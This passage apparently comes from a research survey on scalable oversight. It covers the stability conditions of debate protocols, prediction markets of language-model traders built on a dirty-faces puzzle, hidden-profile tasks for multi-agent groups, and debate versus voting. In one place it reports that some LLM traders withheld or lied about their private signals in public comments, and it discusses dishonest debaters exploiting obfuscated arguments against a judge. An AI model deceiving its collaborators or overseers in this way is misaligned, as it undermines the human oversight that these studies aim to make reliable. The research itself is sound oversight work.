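The percentages illustrate sensitivity and are not a theorem from the paper. They assume independent mistakes, whereas stability covers the worst possible pattern of mistakes. If Bob's errors are correlated so that he always misjudges exactly one of the 100 subclaims, he gets the parity wrong every time, because a single mistake always changes a parity. The requirement that all 100 be true is fragile only in some cases, since one mistake can't change the answer if several subclaims are false.

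Alice can make an argument more stable by backing each human judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if there is enough such evidence, but their protocol can't check that the pieces are independent. If ten test reports all rely on the same faulty instrument, the vote can be unanimous and wrong. The overseer therefore needs the evidence to be independent to avoid accepting a wrong answer, as well as to help an honest Alice win.

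### What the stability condition leaves out

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about how serious obfuscated arguments are. She pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She was responding to the original stability condition, which was stricter in this respect because it required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. She also thought the protocol didn't solve the 2020 examples.

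Irving agreed with her and said that he and his colleagues hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, since obfuscated arguments could now only stop an honest debater from winning and no longer helped a dishonest one. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. An overseer could already have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would have thrown out good arguments too.

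Stable arguments may still be common enough to be useful. Barnes thought debaters in the human experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find such evidence in practice.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities and access to the same knowledge, as two copies of a model might. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't counter. An overseer who gives each debater different files breaks the assumption of shared knowledge. Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses flaws that neither side can find, but offers no guarantee when one side has private information.

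### How much checking a debate needs

How much a human judge has to check depends on what Bob can do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the length of the question. The method is again cross-examination, but the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error, even one that an obfuscated argument would hide from a debater with limited computing power.

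Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their protocol keeps the stability condition but replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

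Suppose Alice argues that a finding holds because a majority of published papers support it, and she claims that 66 of 99 do. If there is no such majority, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so picking one at random exposes a false claim at least a quarter of the time. With three levels of such claims, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. About 300 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability, even though the bottom level has almost a million claims. If Alice instead claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the finding, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, because a single false claim would overturn it.

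Li and colleagues argue that this restriction is reasonable, since people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. Their protocol also improves on the earlier guarantee. The new guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgments is through asking for them. With d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, the number of checks must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. To get the parity of 100 separate judgments right 90% of the time, Bob and the judge need at least 80 checks between them. Splitting the parity into smaller steps doesn't help. A tree that combines 128 judgments two at a time has a ρ of only 2 at each step, but it has seven levels, so ρᵈ is still 2⁷ = 128.

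Debate theorems in which a human makes the final decision generally treat that person's judgments as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption in a simpler setting, where one person questions one model. They find that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail because of a human mistake. A person with an independent 1% chance of error on each check would complete 80 checks without a mistake only about 45% of the time.

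## Do language models that trade on split information reach the right price?

The theorems about separable securities assume that traders draw every possible conclusion from a price. Galanis ran 4,076 small prediction markets to test whether language models do this. Most of the markets reached the right price when the last trader needed to infer little from the others' trades. In the hardest case, two thirds of the markets run with the strongest models ended at a price near 0.5, although the traders' combined signals were enough to determine the answer.

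### One company, three countries

In every market, three traders bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million next quarter. The answer depends on whether sales will be high in countries A, B and C. Sales in each country are equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, and all the traders know this. The traders, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, take turns in that order under a logarithmic market scoring rule, with one trade per round. A market lasts 3, 6 or 9 rounds, so Carol always makes the last trade.

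In the easiest structure, the answer is "yes" if sales are high in at least two countries. Alice knows whether sales are high in A, Bob knows about B and Carol knows about C. Suppose sales are high in all three. Alice knows that one more country with high sales would make the answer "yes", so she moves the price to 0.75. She would have moved it to 0.25 if sales in A were low, so Bob can tell they are high. He knows sales in B are high too, so he moves the price to 1, and Carol leaves it there.

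Galanis made the task harder by changing the rule, the facts or who knows what.

| Structure | "Yes" requires high sales in | Each trader knows about | Sales are in fact high in | Correct prices in rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries | One country | A, B and C | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three | One country | A and B only | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three | One country | A, B and C | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
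| Very hard | Exactly two | The other two countries | A, B and C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the medium structure, Carol knows that sales in C are low, which is enough to determine the answer. Since she also trades last, a market can reach the right price even if no trader learns anything from the prices.

In the hard structure, Carol has to infer both of the other signals, and the direction of the trades can mislead her. The chance that sales are high in all three countries is 0.125 at the start, but the market opens at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When Alice learns that sales in A are high, her estimate rises to 0.25, yet she has to lower the price to report it. Carol can recognize this as good news only if she works out that Alice would have lowered the price to 0 if sales in A were low.

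### The dirty-faces market

In the very hard structure, Alice knows about B and C, Bob knows about A and C, and Carol knows about A and B. Alice sees high sales in both of her countries, so the answer is "yes" only if sales in A are low, and she moves the price to 0.5. She would have done the same if only one of her countries had high sales. If both had low sales, she would have known the answer was "no" and moved the price to 0. Her trade therefore shows that at least one of B and C has high sales.

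Bob's best trade then depends on what he sees:

| Sales in A | Sales in C | What Bob can conclude | Price after Bob's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | At most one country has high sales | 0 |
| High | Low | Sales in B must be high, which makes exactly two | 1 |
| Low | High | "Yes" only if sales in B are high | 0.5 |
| High | High | "Yes" only if sales in B are low | 0.5 |

Bob is in the last row, so he leaves the price at 0.5. Everyone can now infer that sales in C are high, because Bob would otherwise have moved the price to 0 or 1. Carol already knows that sales in A and B are high. She concludes that sales are high in all three, so the answer is "no", and she moves the price to 0. To conclude this, she has to work out what Bob would have inferred from Alice's trade if sales in C had been low.

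Galanis based this structure on a well-known puzzle about dirty faces, also told with muddy children or colored hats. Three girls wear red hats, and each can see only the other two. Their teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know her own hat's color, so the other two hats can't both be white. The second says she doesn't know either. If the third girl's hat were white, the second would have known that her own was red, so the third girl can conclude that hers is red. Traders in the market don't need an announcement like the teacher's, because a trader who sees low sales in two countries already knows that the answer is "no".

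*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) follows the puzzle through two centuries of writing on logic and literature. In the puzzle's usual form, all the children answer at once in each round, and if k children are muddy, they work out in round k that they are. Each additional muddy child therefore adds a level of reasoning about what the others know.

A market of honest traders can fail on the question "exactly two of three" under some priors when each trader holds one bit. Here each trader holds two bits, which makes the security separable. It passes the voting test if each trader votes 4 after seeing one high and one low, −1 after seeing two high, and −10 after seeing two low. The votes then add up to 7 when exactly two countries have high sales and to a negative number otherwise (−3 when all three do, −2 when one does and −30 when none does). The securities in the other three structures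 are separable too.

### Where the prices ended

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026, using eight models in twelve teams of three. The models ranged from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each trader started with £1,000. Every prompt repeated the rules, the trading history and the trader's own earlier notes, and listed how far trades of various sizes would move the price.

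The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 1 in the easy and medium structures, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the very hard one. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, "right" means within 0.1 of the true value, "near 0.5" means within 0.1 of 0.5, and "badly wrong" means more than 0.9 from the true value. The remaining markets ended outside these three ranges.

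| Structure | Models | Right | Near 0.5 | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very hard | April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

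In the very hard structure, the stronger models were badly wrong much less often but were right no more often. The four most capable January teams show the same pattern, with 22.2% of their markets right, 56.2% near 0.5 and 9.0% badly wrong. An overseer who acts on prices would be better off with a market stuck at 0.5 than with a confidently wrong one, but would learn nothing from a price of 0.5.

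The perfect score in the medium structure is weak evidence that the models can combine split information, because Carol could get the answer from her own signal. Only that signal differs in the hard structure, where the April models succeeded about half the time. Almost a fifth of their markets ended close to 0 when the true value was 1. Carol may have taken it as bad news when Alice lowered the price, although Galanis doesn't test this explanation.

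Galanis also used only one combination of sales figures in each structure, so a market could be right by luck. For example, the least capable teams' prices drifted toward 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structures, although the true value was 1 in one and 0 in the other. The most capable January teams' prices closely followed the correct path in the easy and medium structures, which is better evidence that those models reasoned correctly about the market.

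In January, trading barely improved average accuracy across the four structures. The final price had an average squared error of 0.266, compared with 0.274 for the opening price, which Galanis chose without using the signals. The typical market became much more accurate, but large errors in a minority of markets nearly canceled the gain. With the April models, trading reduced the error from 0.277 to 0.149. But in the very hard structure, their average error was 0.36 after three rounds and 0.26 after nine, both worse than the 0.25 that a price fixed at 0.5 would have had.

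In January the traders also lost money, an average of £46 each, whereas traders who made every inference correctly would have gained £25. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made a profit.

### Why the structure is not to blame

All four securities are separable, and honest traders who infer correctly reach the true value in three trades. The price therefore doesn't stop changing too early, which is what happens with the XOR.

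The three-round markets also make it unlikely that the traders were holding back for profit. Each trader moves only once in these markets, so none can gain by bluffing or waiting. Yet in the very hard structure, the January markets had an average squared error of 0.46 with three rounds, slightly worse than 0.43 with six and 0.44 with nine. The remaining explanation is the traders' own reasoning, including how they turn a belief into a trade.

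In one market in the easy structure, that went wrong even though the price came out right. The trader in Alice's position correctly put the chance of "yes" at 0.75. Moving the price there from 0.5 would have taken about 110 shares and earned her £13 on average. She bought 534, which moved the price to 0.995, and wrote in her private notes that that price was still below what she believed. At her own estimate of 0.75, the trade would lose about £65 on average. The other two traders then bought 500 shares each.

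By round 4 the price had reached £1.00, which was correct, but Alice still put the chance at 0.75 in her notes. She thought the others might have good news, but also that her own large purchase might have made them overconfident. If Bob had seen low sales in B, he would have wanted to lower the price to £0.50, so his purchase should have convinced her that his news was good. An overseer looking only at the final price would count this market as a success.

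Language models can also trade poorly when nobody has to infer an answer from split signals. In a double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell, and in theory the price settles where supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language models approach this price less reliably than markets of people, with large differences between model families. Some of the errors in Galanis's markets may therefore come from poor trading, although the prompts listed the effects of different trades to prevent this.

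A price of 0.5 can even be the right response to unreliable partners. Suppose Carol thinks that if sales in C were low, Bob would have worked out the answer with probability q and moved the price to 1, and would otherwise have left it at 0.5. When she sees 0.5, she should put the probability of "yes" at

(1 − q)/(2 − q).

This is 0.09 if q is 0.9 and 0.4 if q is 1/3, so if Carol reasons perfectly but expects little of Bob, she should leave the price close to 0.5. The prompt's warning that other traders might try to manipulate the price gave her some reason to doubt him. The final prices don't show whether Carol missed the inference or distrusted Bob. Ostrovsky's theorem rules out such distrust by assuming that everyone knows the others are rational.

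### Comments, planning and advice

In about half of the markets, the traders could post public comments. This should have made the very hard structure trivial, since Alice and Bob both know about sales in C and either could have told Carol. Comments made no significant difference, although the experiment could have detected an average effect as small as 7% of the standard deviation in the markets' errors.

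The traders seldom shared much. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Traders withheld or lied more in the three harder structures than in the easy one. In the market described above, Alice said publicly that "yes" was much more likely than the price suggested, but didn't mention country A.

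In addition to the problem of limited inference, traders here have no reward for revealing their signals. A trader who will trade again can lose money by revealing its signal, while one with no trades left neither loses nor gains by doing so. A trader that planned ahead would therefore have little reason to hide its signal on its last turn, but Alice and Bob were hardly more open then than on other turns. The models revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market ran for nine rounds. Those rounds are the possible market lengths, but they are also always Carol's turns, so the cause could be either the round number or her position.

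Galanis also told some traders to maximize their profit over all rounds and others to consider only the current one. In theory, this shouldn't affect the final price of a separable security, and it didn't. But it didn't noticeably change how honest the comments were either, which suggests the models weren't carrying out long-term plans in the first place.

Running the market for longer made no significant difference. The opening price also made no significant difference on average, although in the very hard structure the worst fifth of markets did worse when they opened closer to the truth.

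In a further 1,728 markets, the same January models received a summary of the earlier results before trading. The summary included, for example, the findings that trading third was most profitable and that comments didn't affect accuracy. Prices didn't improve, and the traders became more secretive. This is a weak test of whether models can learn to infer signals from prices, since the summary didn't explain how.

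Training may work better than advice, since the small networks that Shi and colleagues trained on chained parity learned to extract all the information from each other's probabilities. But their task was easier in one respect, because every new piece of information changed the announced probability, whereas Carol has to learn from a price that stays the same.

### The same puzzle in words

Galanis asked each model in a separate session to describe the dirty-faces puzzle, and the descriptions were fairly accurate. But in their comments and notes, none of the traders appeared to recognize the puzzle in the market.

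Some models solve the written version almost perfectly. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave models a description of ten people and everything those people had said so far. They then asked what one person could conclude about their own status in the first round when that person had enough information to know it. The table shows the models' scores, where 1 is perfect. The familiar stories are classics such as the muddy children, while the new ones keep the same logic but use settings such as a health screening.

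| Model | Everyone sees all the others, familiar stories | Everyone sees all the others, new stories | Random partial views, familiar stories | Random partial views, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing the story made almost no difference when everyone could see everyone else. In that version, a simple formula is enough to find the round in which each person learns the answer. When each person could see only a random subset of the others, the model had to track which possibilities each statement ruled out, and scores fell sharply. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded mainly by matching the puzzle to a familiar pattern.

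Galanis's very hard structure resembles the version of the puzzle in which everyone sees everyone else, because each trader knows about every country except one. The unfamiliar sales story is therefore unlikely to fully explain the failures there. But the traders take turns, see prices instead of statements such as "I don't know", and bet on whether exactly two countries have high sales instead of working out the result for the country they don't know about. Any of these differences could hide the pattern. The traders also have less reason to trust one another than the people in the puzzle, who always answer truthfully and reason perfectly.

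Claude Opus 4.6, one of the April traders, answered only 46% of the standard muddy-children questions correctly, about the same as guessing yes or no. Gabay and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation, which could have hurt a model that needed to work through the problem in writing. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how well the model does when it can reason before answering.

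### How people do

Many people also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Galanis cites a 2001 experiment by Weber in which almost everyone solved the simplest version of the dirty-faces game, but far fewer solved versions that required more steps. Kneeland estimated in 2015 that 93% of people in another set of games acted rationally. By the same estimate, only 44% reached the third level, where they also expected others to be rational and to expect rationality from others, and 22% reached the fourth. Carol needs the third level because she has to rely on Bob having relied on Alice.

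Galanis concludes that language models and people reason to a similar depth about what others know. The comparison is approximate because no people traded in these markets.

Laboratory markets with human traders also have mixed results. In one of the first such experiments, Plott and Sunder (1988) found that traders pooled their private information under some conditions but not others. Traders succeeded, for example, when they could trade a separate security for each possible outcome. Page and Siemroth (2021) examined 664 markets from five earlier experiments and found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

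An uninformative price can also persist. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted the prices in 817 real prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) adapts Plott and Sunder's design to ten GPT-5.2 traders with private signals. In pilot runs, traders instructed to avoid risk put most or all of their money into other investments and rarely traded, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment. An overseer could likewise miss what its agents know if they have safer ways to earn a reward than trading.

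### What happens with an XOR

Galanis's four structures don't include an XOR. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested one with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in Galanis's markets. The model had to predict a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1. One copy saw an unrelated coin flip, and another saw the XOR of that flip and the bit.

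Each copy on its own correctly gave even odds. Qian also showed both signals to a single copy, with a description of how they were produced. Its predictions captured 0.62 of the 0.69 units of information available, or about 90%. Combining the separate copies' probabilities with a formula that treats the signals as independent given the answer still gave even odds.

Qian didn't have the copies trade on the XOR, but honest trades would have left the price at 0.5. The model could solve the XOR once it had both signals, so a smarter trader wouldn't fix this market. Better reasoning could fix the dirty-faces market, because correct trades there reveal everything Carol needs.

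Qian also ran markets with other information structures, in which the winners of each round shared all the money bet. In one, three traders saw the same bit with different amounts of noise. The trader who saw it clearly ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. This didn't make the price less accurate, because the other two had no information that the winner lacked.

In another market, two traders always saw the same bit but in some runs ended up with very different amounts of money. Both tended to bet everything on one outcome, so one bad bet could ruin either of them for good. If a ruined trader were the only one with a particular signal, that signal could no longer affect the price in later rounds.

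## Do language models that talk to each other surface what only one of them knows?

Two agents that can talk, instead of only stating estimates, can work out the XOR of their bits by telling each other what the bits are. Talking removes the reason that estimates stop changing before the agents have pooled what they know, and if all the agents want the right answer, none of them gains by keeping quiet. But each agent still has to realize that it may know something the others don't. Groups of language models often fail to realize this, and the traders in Galanis's markets also seldom used their public comments to share signals.

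### The hidden profile

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the *hidden-profile task*. Some facts are known to everybody in the group, and these favor a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the right option looks best only when the group combines them. Nobody knows in advance which facts are private.

Suppose four agents must choose between suppliers A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favor and one in B's, and each knows one more point in B's favor that the others don't. Each agent sees three points for A and two for B, so all four vote for A, even though together they know three points for A and five for B.

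This is easier than an XOR, because each private fact changes its holder's estimate. If suppliers A and B start at even odds and each independent point in a supplier's favor doubles its odds, the shared facts alone give A an 80% chance of being the better choice. All the facts together give A a 20% chance. An agent with one private point for B puts A's chance at 67%, so stating that number would reveal that it knows something in B's favor. Saying only "I prefer A" would not, because the shared facts already favor A.

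*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. The facts about the truck and the fire are complements, since neither is much evidence about the tunnel without the other.

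### How much the talk loses

Li, Naito and Shirado gave the tasks to 15 models from four families, mostly in groups of four copies of the same model. After discussion, the agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts chose it 80.7% of the time. Discussion failed to recover this difference of about 51 points. Most tasks have three options, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

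*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) and *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same tasks with other models.

| Source | Models | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts, no discussion | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Naito and Shirado | Average of 15 | 30.1% | 80.7% | 50.6 |
| Li, Naito and Shirado | Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best of the 15) | 67.1% | 98.1% | 31.0 |
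| Imel and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 61.5% | 29.7 |
| Imel and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 89.7% | 65.1 |
| Babu and colleagues | Average of 12 | 26.7% | 69.9% | 43.2 |
| Babu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 52.3 |

A model that does better at the task on its own doesn't reliably do better in a group. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does far better than Llama 3.1 8B when given all the facts, but worse after a discussion.

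Splitting the facts among group members lowered accuracy less for people than for GPT-4.1 agents. Li, Naito and Shirado also ran three of the tasks with 24 groups of four people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents that had all the facts scored 73.3%.

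The losses don't show how often ordinary discussions fail. Li, Naito and Shirado generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share, so the shared facts are misleading by design. The prompt also limits each message to one or two sentences. An agent can fit one private fact in that space, but if it doesn't know which of its facts are private, it can't list them all.

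Most of the loss occurs because agents never mention their private facts. Imel and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions and found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The search compared wording, so it would have missed paraphrases. But another copy of the model that read the whole transcript answered correctly only 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a copy that saw neither the facts nor the transcript. The discussion had mostly repeated the misleading shared facts.

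An agent can state its fact under the rules and has no reason to hide it, but it fails to infer, before it speaks, that the others may need it. Once everyone agrees on the wrong option, the group has little reason to look further.

### Getting the private facts into the conversation

Li, Naito and Shirado tried several prompts on three tasks with GPT-4.1. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when they told the agents that their information differed, and to 46.7% when they told them to share everything. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and had fallen to 13.3% by 20. Groups of three gained 35 percentage points from talking and groups of seven gained less than one, but the groups of seven had only five tasks, and those tasks were different.

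Asking one agent in a group of four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Changing the rules of the discussion helped more. In an "exchange, then decide" format, every agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and remaining doubts before voting. The researchers also tested a secretary that summarized each round, and a version in which every agent's first message automatically listed everything it knew.

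| Rule, on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Every agent lists all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

The bottom row shows that these models can combine the facts once they have them. The size of the improvements is less certain, because the two Gemini models scored much higher in ordinary discussion on the full benchmark (55.0% and 39.4%).

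Babu and colleagues added a controller that directs the conversation. Before each turn, every agent reports its probabilities. The controller then challenges the leading answer, asks a dissenter to explain, asks for a fact nobody has mentioned, or calls on an agent that has said little. It tries out these options before choosing one, which takes extra computation. The simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83% accuracy. Its accuracy fell most when the researchers stopped it from calling on quiet agents. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they come from 45 of the 65 tasks, so the comparison with ordinary discussion is approximate.

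Whether an overseer should favor rare facts depends on whether those facts support the right option. Imel and colleagues tested this on 60 new decisions, such as choosing a hospital's scanner supplier, by changing who held which facts while keeping the facts the same. A language model then made each decision from a short set of notes. When the private facts supported the right option and the shared ones didn't, notes that favored the rarest facts led to the right choice 90 to 97% of the time. When the private facts were the misleading ones, notes chosen the same way led to it only 18 to 40% of the time. Across all the arrangements, favoring the rarest facts did no better than choosing facts at random.

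The models also gave too much weight to repetition. In the version with misleading shared facts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time when its notes contained every fact, each labeled with the agents who had stated it, and 97.2% of the time without the labels. The model treated repetition by four agents as extra evidence, even though they were repeating a fact that the researchers had given to all of them.

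### When the agents know that the data is split

Agents can also fail when the task makes it obvious that they need one another's data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which could exchange messages or files. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number overall, one agent could collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent might need data from any other.

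On average, 36.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents had the correct answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The success rate of groups of two GPT-OSS-120B agents was 15% to 49% lower than that of one agent with all the data, depending on the type of task. With 50 agents, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder types.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the simplest tasks, 88% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were close to correct, but only 62% were exactly right. This gap is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because an agent could come close to the right total without ever receiving another agent's number.

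*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates these possibilities by controlling what information the agents pass on. In its simplest task, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered, which is the XOR problem again. In a harder version, the product must also meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining two agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for each of the three models tested, while a model given the facts themselves was right in all 60. Since 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible, always answering "no" would have done about as well as combining the probabilities.

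An agent may fail to share a useful fact because it doesn't know which facts matter. In another task, one agent had an error code, the other had a table of up to 64 codes, and messages had to be short. Two Qwen3.5 models were right in all 100 cases when the agent with the code sent it first, but in 74 when the other agent had to send table entries without knowing the code. The small model Gemma 4 E4B gained nothing from the chance to send the code first, because it failed to do so in 32 of 50 cases.

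The probabilities that language models state can also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues had models with different views of a maze exchange either proposed moves or a probability for each move. Exchanging probabilities often worked no better than exchanging moves. The probabilities helped consistently after the researchers corrected them based on how often the models had been right when they gave similar numbers.

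Splitting evidence can improve a group's answer when the shared part isn't misleading. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast the answers to 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. All three saw the most relevant half of the documents, and each also saw a separate part of the rest.

| What the three agents saw and exchanged | Accuracy |
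|---|---|
| Split evidence, no discussion | 74.1% |
| Split evidence, exchange of forecasts only | 70.4% |
| Split evidence, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 77.9% |
| All the evidence, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 75.7% |

Here the group beat the best single agent, which scored 69.9% with all the evidence. Splitting the evidence gained only about eight questions over giving every agent all of it, but exchanging reasons made a larger difference. Rational agents with different evidence can gain information by exchanging numbers alone, as the OR market showed, though Li, Tao and colleagues argue that such an exchange can only lose information. A more likely explanation than theirs is that the models used each other's numbers badly.

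### Discussion that adds no new evidence

Researchers also use "multi-agent debate" for a format without opposing sides or a judge. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle on a final answer by vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit comes from the vote.

In their model, each agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, which changes the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. In a particular discussion, the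 probability might rise to 0.7 or fall to 0.5, but the average across discussions stays at 0.6.

An agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale. The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. It also assumes that agents count answers equally and ignore the reasons behind them. The observer's probabilities in Ostrovsky's proof are martingales too, but that observer gives the truth a higher probability on average as evidence comes in. Choi and colleagues' agents don't, because the answers they count contain no new evidence about the question.

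Discussion can even undo the benefit of voting. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

Experiments on seven standard tests fit this account. Five agents based on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 76.9% accuracy when they voted without talking, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Average accuracy per agent barely changed between rounds of debate.

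Other assumptions lead to different results. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

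The martingale result doesn't apply when an agent states a fact that the others lack. In the supplier example, voting without discussion is certain to fail because all four agents prefer A. Choi and colleagues improved ordinary debate by having agents keep any answer that matched the majority. In a hidden profile, that rule would commit the agents to the wrong answer before anyone had mentioned a private fact.

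### Debates in front of a judge

Recent experiments on debate as a form of oversight mostly don't test whether models pool their knowledge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, a strong model answers a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy of it acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this with *consultancy*, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic. The debaters and the judge all see the same problem and answer, so none of them has private evidence.

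The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
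| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from a critic. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

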